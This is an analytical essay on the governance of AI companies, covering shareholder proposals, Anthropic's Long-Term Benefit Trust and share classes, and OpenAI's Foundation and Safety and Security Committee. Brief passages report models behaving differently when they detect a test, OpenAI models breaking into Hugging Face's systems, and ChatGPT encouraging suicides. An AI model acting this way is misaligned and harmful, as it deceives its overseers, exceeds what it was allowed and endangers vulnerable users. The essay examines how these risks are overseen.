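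Alphabet, by contrast, weakened Google's AI Principles in 2025 by dropping its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Investors had been filing AI proposals at the company since at least 2024, and one won 18.5% of the vote in June of that year. This fairly strong vote on one AI issue did not stop Alphabet from loosening its commitments on another, though it might have gone further without the proposals.

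A change that follows a shareholder proposal may have had other causes. The best evidence that the proposal caused it is a bargain in which the company promises something and the shareholder withdraws the proposal. Microsoft made such a bargain when it agreed to keep accepting shareholder proposals through 2027, but this concerned shareholders' rights, not AI safety. The next best test would be to compare similar companies that did and did not receive an AI proposal, but only a few companies have received one, and they differ greatly in size and business.

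Microsoft's shareholders will next vote on 8 December 2026, at a meeting that will again be online, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026). The ballot includes the religious investors' proposal on human rights. To pass, it would need nearly twice the support that the due diligence proposal won in 2025.

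## Anthropic's trust and the case for insulating directors from shareholders

Most outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta rejected every AI proposal in 2026, so giving shareholders more power might not make an AI company more cautious. Anthropic designed its governance around a similar worry years before it sold shares to the public. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than investors, the power to choose most of its directors. The trust has up to five trustees, who should have no financial interest in the company.

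### Why the designers distrusted the usual arrangement

In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic argued that shareholders' powers over directors, and the common practice of paying directors in stock, push the board to put shareholders' financial interests first. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves to some extent by demanding better terms, but members of the public who have no dealings with the company can't. Economists call the costs that a transaction imposes on such people externalities, and pollution is the usual example.

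Anthropic argued that making directors accountable to shareholders serves the public less well as a company's externalities grow, and that AI's externalities might be larger than any before. Its examples ranged from economic disruption to "fundamental threats to humanity". Laws and social norms restrain other industries with large externalities, but in Anthropic's view they had not caught up with AI. The company's status as a public benefit corporation allowed directors to weigh harm to the public against profit, but gave them no incentive to do so.

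Anthropic said that profit and public benefit mostly went together, and it did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business. It was worried about rare, extreme decisions, when shareholders might press for profit at the wrong moment. For example, tests might suggest that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, just as a competitor is about to release its own model. Three more months of testing could cost shareholders billions of dollars, while most of the benefit would go to people who own no shares. A director who needs the trustees' votes has less personal reason to release the model than one who needs shareholders' votes.

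The case against relying on shareholders is fairly convincing. The votes at Alphabet and Meta are consistent with it, although none of those proposals concerned the release of a model. The law also supports it. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, cites *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a July 2026 ruling in which Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of traditional corporations must focus solely on stockholders' wealth, while directors of public benefit corporations must balance it against other people's interests.

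It is harder to show that trustees would do better. Having no shares removes one reason to neglect the public, but it doesn't give a trustee a reason to work hard on the public's behalf. A trustee who never asks about catastrophic risks loses no money and can't be voted out by the public. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic admitted some of this uncertainty in 2023, when it called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the arrangement to others.

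### A purpose trust with one share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it serves an aim rather than particular people. It shares Anthropic's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company strikes the balance that public benefit status requires. An ordinary trust holds property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, so someone else needs the power to enforce it.

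The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. The lawyers who helped design the trust explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic wanted a gradual start so it could correct mistakes, and because it thought young companies work best with few people to consult. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four.

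Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026, the only original trustee still serving was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty.

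The trustees do not decide whether to release a model. Anthropic said in its prospectus that they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise the company and choose directors. If they thought a release was reckless, their strongest response would be to replace the directors they elect, and the new directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

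This could take much longer than releasing a model. It also depends on the board hearing about the release in time. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such a decision to Anthropic's board. The trust may therefore be better at choosing directors who will be careful over several years than at stopping the release of a particular model.

### Control of Anthropic since the public offering

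After its public offering in November 2026, Anthropic had five classes of common stock. The public can buy only Class A, which carries one vote per share. Class N, held mainly by business partners including Amazon and Google, has the same economic rights but no votes except where the law requires them. The other three classes carry no economic rights and exist to give particular groups a say in how the company is governed.

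Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds it, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. The founders therefore decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair, are both directors.

The founders' economic stake is much smaller, so they could not have kept control without Class F. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. At that ratio, each founder's roughly 240 million Class A shares are worth about 1.4% of the company, and the founders' combined holding about 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% before the offering, one of the smallest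 in recent decades for a founder-chief executive taking a company public. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This is the main situation in which public shareholders could decide an outcome. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

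Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which they can vote only on limited matters. The board's nominating committee can refer certain appointments or removals to an employee vote. Employees could therefore check the trust, but only if the committee refers a decision to them, so it matters who sits on the committee. Because Anthropic, like SpaceX, is a "controlled company", Nasdaq does not require it to leave nominations to independent directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a blogger who follows AI, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

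| Who | Appointing and removing people | Blocking decisions | Changing the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes four of seven directors; trustees elect their own successors | Has no direct power over management's decisions | Can agree changes with the board or with other stockholders, under the 2023 design |
| Seven co-founders (Class F) | Elect the other three directors | Can defeat any general shareholder resolution | Can overrule the trust together with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |
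| Public shareholders (Class A) | Cannot elect a director if the founders vote together | Cannot block anything on a general vote if the founders vote together | Hold at most 49.9% of general votes, including the founders' own Class A shares |
| Employees other than founders (Class E) | Vote on certain appointments or removals if the nominating committee refers them | Vote only on limited matters | Can overrule the trust together with the founders, on Mowshowitz's reading |
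| Business partners (Class N) | None | None, except where the law gives them a vote | None, except where the law gives them a vote |
| Board of directors | Chooses the chief executive; its nominating committee can refer some decisions to employees | Can overrule management | Can agree changes with the trustees |

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. They can still protest at the annual meeting, but the founders' votes will make their support for a proposal look smaller. If a third of Class A votes supported a request for a safety report and the founders opposed it, the proposal would get about 16.6% of the total, assuming everyone voted. If Rule 14a-8 survives, that would be enough to bring the subject back after a second vote, which requires 15%, but not after a third, which requires 25%. To reach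 25%, the proposal would need just over half of the Class A votes, some of which belong to the founders.

The offering also removed a right that private investors had. When Anthropic created the trust, it added a board seat for investors so that the board would hear their views directly. Yasmin Razavi held the seat before the offering. The founders' share now controls that seat too, so even a large pension fund that invests in Anthropic has no guaranteed voice on the board.

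The trust's designers wanted to protect directors from investors who might press for profit. The founders can now outvote those investors on their own, so the trust matters most as a check on the founders. An outsider therefore needs to know how independent the trustees are of the founders, as well as whether they have a financial interest in the company's shares.

Investors without votes can still apply pressure by selling their stock, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and lower the value of employees' shares. Gadinis described the argument that directors elected by the trust could withstand a falling share price quite comfortably. Those directors may keep their seats, but Anthropic would still have to pay for computing power and persuade staff to stay.

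### Whether anyone can override the trust

The 2023 design let the trustees make most changes to the trust by agreement with either the board or the other stockholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats. Anthropic's reason was that an experiment might go wrong and the company needed a way to correct it.

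Critics thought that letting a large enough majority of stockholders remove the trust might defeat its purpose. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not publicly demonstrated that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust's security depends heavily on the size of the majority required. If 60% of the stock were enough, a few large investors and the founders could probably have removed a trust whose decisions they disliked. If it took 95%, almost any significant holder could have blocked its removal. Anthropic did not give the figure when it announced the trust.

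On 7 October 2026, shortly before the offering, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, looked for the override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets out the rights of each class of stock. The certificate did not contain one. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement.

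The trust agreement was not public at that date, and the trust did not have to make public filings about it. A second document, the Voting Agreement, was not public either, but the certificate implied that the trust was a party to it. The post raised the possibility that the Voting Agreement requires the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, but gave no evidence that it does. The post urged Anthropic to publish both documents and said the company might do so as part of the offering.

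The prospectus later that month described a new arrangement. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, an override still exists but depends on people inside the company. Stokel-Walker reported that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties, which is compatible with Mowshowitz's account because the founders and thousands of employees would have to agree with each other. Public shareholders have much less influence than either group.

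This helps protect the trust from a hostile investor who buys up stock. It offers less protection if the founders and staff both want to release a model the trustees think is too dangerous. Employees may then be the most important voters. Some may know about risks the trustees have missed, and many may have joined Anthropic because of its mission. But those who own stock also have money at stake, which is the conflict of interest the designers wanted trustees to avoid.

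OpenAI's history shows why employees matter even without a formal vote. Its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Fortune (2026) reported that nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left. Fortune reported that safety concerns contributed to the dismissal, whereas an independent review that Stokel-Walker cites attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The board had clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the decision last. Anthropic's trustees might face the same problem if they replaced directors to remove Dario Amodei.

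### What the trustees learn

The Class T stock entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Two examples in the October post are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The notice gives the trustees time to speak to the directors they elected, or to replace them.

Notice of a transfer helps the trustees if Anthropic plans to give a powerful model to another organisation, but it might not help them if Anthropic decides to release the model to customers or shorten its safety tests. Directors can demand information about such decisions and could pass it to the trustees, but the trustees would then be relying on the directors whose performance they have to judge.

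Even conscientious trustees would face this problem, because executives may not know about every failure themselves. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, considers Anthropic strong at writing rules and explaining individual decisions, but weaker at monitoring and reporting what goes wrong. The company warned in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that it does not monitor all its deployments. It also warned that it may lose track of some of its own processes as Claude, its AI model, writes most of its code.

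Gadinis points out that insiders in corporate scandals from Enron to FTX knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. The trustees can dismiss directors, but they do not work at the company, so a manager could hide a failure from them too. According to Gadinis, Anthropic recognizes the problem and is developing an evaluator. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to let evaluators work inside the company. If those evaluators reported to the trustees as well as to executives, the trustees would have a source of information independent of management.

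### How far the prospectus commits Anthropic to safety

Anthropic's founders opened the prospectus with a letter recalling that the company had held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, which they said meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". That decision put safety ahead of immediate returns, and the letter gives investors fair warning that the company might do so again.

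However, the letter does not oblige Anthropic to make the same choice next time. Public benefit status requires directors to balance several interests but does not rank safety above the others. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would slow down AI development only if the rest of the industry did the same.

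Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Profits appear in audited accounts, but nobody publishes an equivalent figure for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could release a model because it will speed up medical research, or withhold it because it could help criminals, and defend either decision as serving the mission. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly", and asked whether competition from less restricted Chinese models might lead American companies to rethink their safeguards.

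Directors need some discretion, because nobody could write a rule in advance for every dangerous model. Discretion can also help the public. Gadinis gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's offer because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered whether Musk was a suitable owner. But the more discretion directors have, the more important it is for someone to ask how they used it.

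In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights, discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it clearly conflicts with profit. Anthropic relies mainly on choosing the right people and making them difficult to remove. That approach can work without outside scrutiny, but if it fails, outsiders may not find out.

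### Trustees who choose their successors

The trustees choose their own successors, which protects the mission from investors but also means that nobody outside the group can vote them out. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, made a similar criticism of Ben & Jerry's independent board, telling Fortune that its directors "could do whatever they wanted" and were hard to remove. Unilever had agreed to the board when it bought Ben & Jerry's, to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. After Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, several US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension investments from Unilever.

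Fried was concerned about damage to shareholders, but Anthropic can reply that its investors knew about the trust when they bought its stock. That reply does not apply to the public, who never agreed to let these trustees act for them. The public would find it as hard to remove a trustee who ignored a serious risk as one who damaged profits for no good reason.

Critics who call the trust powerless fear that stockholders can overrule it too easily, while Fried objects to guardians whom owners can't easily remove. No design can fully satisfy both. Trustees have to worry about the wishes of anyone who can easily dismiss them, but if nobody can, they may become careless or pursue their own aims. Requiring a very large majority to override them is a reasonable compromise, but nobody can judge how well it works without knowing the size of that majority and who holds the votes.

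Some critics object to the trustees themselves. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) notes that Fontaine heads a leading national security think tank, and argues that the security establishment gained influence over Anthropic without having to buy it. Anthropic always intended the trustees to include national security experts, who may be well placed to judge whether a model could help a hostile state. Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that it does not simply do what the security establishment wants. As Gadinis noted, it clashed with the federal government to preserve its ban on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

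Mowshowitz criticizes the trust for looking like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and none of the four trustees in October 2026 was known mainly for work on AI safety. The trustees could consult specialists, and Bernanke's experience of a financial crisis may be useful if they have to act quickly. But without a specialist among them, they may find it harder to tell when the company has left something out of a reassuring answer.

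Anyone may criticize these appointments in public, as Jacobin and Mowshowitz did, but the trustees do not have to respond, and outsiders have no formal way to nominate a different candidate. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Four of those five trustees have since left, which weakens the founders' direct link to the trust, but their successors still owe their places to people Anthropic's own board chose.

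### Empty seats and the missing majority

The trust has sometimes been short of members. In August 2026 it had only three of its five trustees, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Stubbs's appointment in October brought the number to four. A smaller group can still elect directors, but each trustee has more influence, and fewer independent people were watching the company while it prepared for one of the largest offerings in history.

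A vacancy on the board had a more direct effect. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined the board in April 2026 as one of the trust's directors. Jay Kreps resigned from another of the trust's seats in May, and it was still empty on 7 October. The trust's four seats therefore cannot all have been full for as long as seven weeks between April and 7 October.

The trust had the right to choose a majority of Anthropic's board, but for more than four months one seat was empty, leaving the trust with three directors and the other stockholders with three. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tied vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted against, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have decided the matter.

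There may be good reasons for the delay. Anthropic needs directors who understand a complicated company and have no conflicting interests, and the October post presumed that Kreps left because of a conflict. Choosing an unsuitable director quickly could do more damage than waiting. But the trustees could have avoided losing their majority by keeping a replacement ready or appointing someone temporarily. They did not have to explain the delay publicly, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had trouble finding a candidate or did not think the vacancy was urgent.

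### Accountability to trustees and to the public

In practice, Anthropic's directors are accountable to the trustees, who decide what the mission requires. Although people often say that a company like Anthropic is accountable to its mission, accountability under Bovens's definition requires a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and a mission is not a forum. Whether the trustees are accountable to the public is a separate question.

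The directors' relationship with the trustees does fairly well on the four tests. The trustees have access to the directors they elect and receive advance notice of some major actions. They have no known right to an explanation of every safety decision, but a director who refused to explain one would risk losing the seat. Replacing four of the seven directors is a severe consequence, if the trustees fill their seats and nobody overrules them.

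An outsider is in a much weaker position. Suppose a biologist believes that Anthropic released a model without properly testing whether it could help someone make a virus. The biologist can write to the trustees, but has no right to a meeting or a reply. The trustees need not publish what they knew about the release or whether they raised it with the directors. If they did nothing, the biologist could not vote against them, and could not sue over the company's duties as a public benefit corporation, because that right belongs to certain stockholders.

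Buying a Class A share would let the biologist take part in Anthropic's annual meeting, where shareholders put questions to the company. But the trust is legally a shareholder too, so its trustees would not be expected to answer. An executive might reply to the biologist about the tests, but the biologist would probably learn little about whether the trustees had done their job.

The trust's designers had good reasons to protect trustees from people who might profit from a reckless decision, but those reasons do not require protecting trustees from questions. The trustees could publish a yearly account of the notices they received, the concerns they raised and the reasons for any long vacancy, leaving out commercial secrets and dangerous technical details. They could also answer questions in public once a year. Neither step would give shareholders more votes or make it easier to remove a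 trustee.

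## OpenAI's nonprofit parent and the attorneys general who watch it

The argument for putting a nonprofit in charge of an AI company comes from charity law, which gives a nonprofit's directors a legal duty to pursue its purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Humanity can't go to court to enforce that purpose, so state attorneys general act on its behalf. OpenAI's parent is a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises the nonprofit because it operates and holds assets there.

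An outsider who distrusts the nonprofit's directors can complain to a state attorney general, whose job includes supervising them. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the company's arrangement the strongest form of mission-focused governance in the industry. But a nonprofit board had controlled OpenAI for years before the current structure, and its most serious attempt to use that control failed.

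### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had full legal control of the for-profit business, and no investor or employee had a vote that could block the dismissal. It announced that it had lost confidence in Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. It gave no examples, so staff and investors had little basis for judging the decision.

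According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, then a director, later testified that the board heard reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days.

That threat was powerful because in 2019 OpenAI had moved all its employees, and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit, into the for-profit business. A federal judge described the move in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it would have had little left to govern if the staff had followed him.

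The staff who signed the letter were not necessarily judging the board's reasons. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in Musk's case that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft. She expected Microsoft to be even less committed to AI safety, according to a news report reposted by SarkariForms.

A new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself. According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. The summary concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. It did not describe the incidents behind the loss of trust, so outsiders could not check the conclusion.

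Former directors testified in 2026 that they had removed Altman because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The trial report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* says Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. If so, the summary's distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it looks, because a board can't ask whether a launch is safe if it doesn't know about the launch.

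Other witnesses raised similar concerns. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman as chief executive, said he had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, the former director Shivon Zilis described several incidents that made her worry about Altman's candour, including one over a large energy supply agreement. Zilis has four children with Musk, and the directors who dismissed Altman had an interest in defending that decision. When asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so."

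Critics concluded that the nonprofit's control had become a formality. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. According to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the nonprofit governance structure.

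Both views leave out how the board handled the dismissal. The board needed the staff's support for its decision to last, but it gave them little reason to support the decision because it did not explain it.

### How the Foundation controls the company

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation initially held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

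The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, called Class N, rather than from the size of this stake. Class N gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry hardly any votes.) The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and OpenAI, sets out the terms. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new kinds of stock that vote on directors. These rights last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up.

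The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits. Under the old arrangement, returns above a very high limit would have gone to the nonprofit. Obsolete describes the change as an enormous loss for the public, only slightly offset by the promise of extra shares. OpenAI says that ordinary stock aligns everyone's long-term incentives. But it also means that a delay that lowers the share price leaves the Foundation with less money for its charitable work. Anthropic designed its trust to avoid this conflict.

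Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. According to OpenAI, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all of them except Zico Kolter, the head of the Safety and Security Committee, sat on both boards. The OpenAI Foundation then announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's. If nobody else has joined or left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are on both.

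OpenAI says the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's board avoids "fragmented governance". Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the Not For Private Gain campaign, told Obsolete that the overlap significantly undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. If the company's board made a reckless decision, most of the people with the power to replace it would have to remove themselves. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. He pointed out that the Foundation's directors still owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can continue to enforce.

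The agreement with California addresses the overlap between the two boards partly by requiring directors who serve on both to take a yearly course on their duties to each, provided by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. Most of the company's directors must also be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Obsolete reported that Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo each run businesses that are OpenAI customers or could benefit from its commercial activity. Not For Private Gain raised similar concerns about Vélez and Vince, whose companies OpenAI features on its website as customers.

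OpenAI also had a year to ensure that a second Foundation director, in addition to Kolter, had no seat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that it had not done so, and Christiano's appointment appears to answer the complaint. Christiano fits Delaware's wording, which requires at least two such directors, but California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025. The difference may not matter much, and a newcomer who has never voted on the company's business is arguably more independent.

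### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI originally proposed that the nonprofit stop overseeing the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent five weeks later, OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

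OpenAI agreed that spring to keep the nonprofit in control after both attorneys general engaged with the company and prompted it to do so, according to Jennings's office. This was a larger concession than shareholders won from Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft in the 2026 season. In return for further commitments, the two officials agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the restructuring.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Who receives notice or information |
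|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests | No routine notice of individual decisions |
| Releasing models | The Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or halt a release | California, before any material change to the committee's authority |
| The committee's right of approval | A contract between the company and the Foundation | California receives the contract and any material amendments |
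| Control of the company | The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, weaker Class N rights, or a move out of California | California; Delaware receives advance notice of significant governance changes |
| Progress towards the mission | Regular meetings with officials and a public report at least once a year | California attends the meetings; anyone can read the report |

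Directors of other public benefit corporations may count lost revenue as a reason to release a model, but OpenAI's directors may not when the issue is safety or security. They could still argue that the mission favours a release, perhaps because the revenue would pay for research that benefits humanity. OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety or security issues, according to Not For Private Gain, so outsiders cannot tell how often this rule applies.

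The notice requirements mostly protect OpenAI's governance structure. OpenAI must notify California before it weakens the Foundation's control, but the agreement does not require it to give notice before releasing a dangerous model or to report a serious incident afterward. Officials may learn of such releases and incidents at their meetings with OpenAI. Senior managers must be available for these meetings every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year.

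If California objects to a proposed change of control, it can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but the agreement does not give it an explicit veto, so it would probably have to go to court. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the agreement. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Members of the public are not parties to it, so they depend on the attorney general to enforce it.

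The attorneys general had more bargaining power before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed them not to object. Now they would have to show that the company had broken a promise or a legal duty. They have been somewhat willing to press it on safety. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, they told OpenAI's board that "the recent deaths are unacceptable" and that they would enforce the company's duty to deploy AI safely. OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT treats users in a mental health crisis the day before the attorneys general announced their decisions on the restructuring.

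Obsolete argued that the law allowed the restructuring only if it advanced the mission better than the existing arrangement, and suggested that politics had influenced the outcome. Both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI is a large employer with influential lobbyists. The agreement with California provides some evidence of political influence. Six of its nine introductory clauses concern jobs, tax revenue and other benefits to the state, and OpenAI's first commitment is to keep its headquarters there. An attorney general who values those benefits may hesitate to sue. But the agreement also contains safety conditions that OpenAI had not originally offered, so the state's economic interests did not determine the whole outcome.

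Other critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a counterexample, though its reversal partly supports Weissman's point. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence.

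### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the part of this structure closest to releases. Its members include Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has also joined. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Only the committee's chair is barred from the company's board, and OpenAI lists Nakasone as a member of both the committee and the board.

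The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. A contract also gives it what the agreement with California calls an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. It can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. For example, if tests suggested that a model was just below OpenAI's threshold for helping someone make a biological weapon, the committee could hold the model back because it did not trust the tests. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power.

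Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives all the information that directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety. These rights would have been of limited use before ChatGPT's launch, because executives reportedly had not told the board about it. The committee's right to approve models is more useful, because the committee can refuse approval until it has the evidence it wants.

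The committee has done this in practice. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. He testified in spring 2026, so the two requests predate OpenAI's decision that September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. His testimony is the best public evidence that the Foundation's power over releases is more than theoretical, although he was describing his own committee's work and the available account gives no dates or reasons.

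The information came from a lawsuit, and the committee doesn't have to announce when it delays a model, overrules the company or lets a disputed release go ahead. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract that sets out the right of approval and the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

The campaigners found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members serve part-time, and the Foundation has hired people for grant-making and general operations. The company must give the Foundation any staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree. So if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation is partly responsible. Without its own staff, the committee has to rely on the company's employees to find problems and explain them.

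After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. But outsiders could not find out whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to answer that question in its first annual report on the mission, due that autumn. The agreement requires the report to show progress towards the mission but does not require it to cover the committee's decisions.

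### Musk's lawsuit and the right to sue

Musk, who had donated about $38 million to OpenAI, sued in August 2024. He argued that OpenAI and its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit, open-source project into a closed, for-profit one. OpenAI replied that a donor had no right to enforce such a trust. Some legal experts also doubted his case. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control whether a nonprofit becomes a for-profit.

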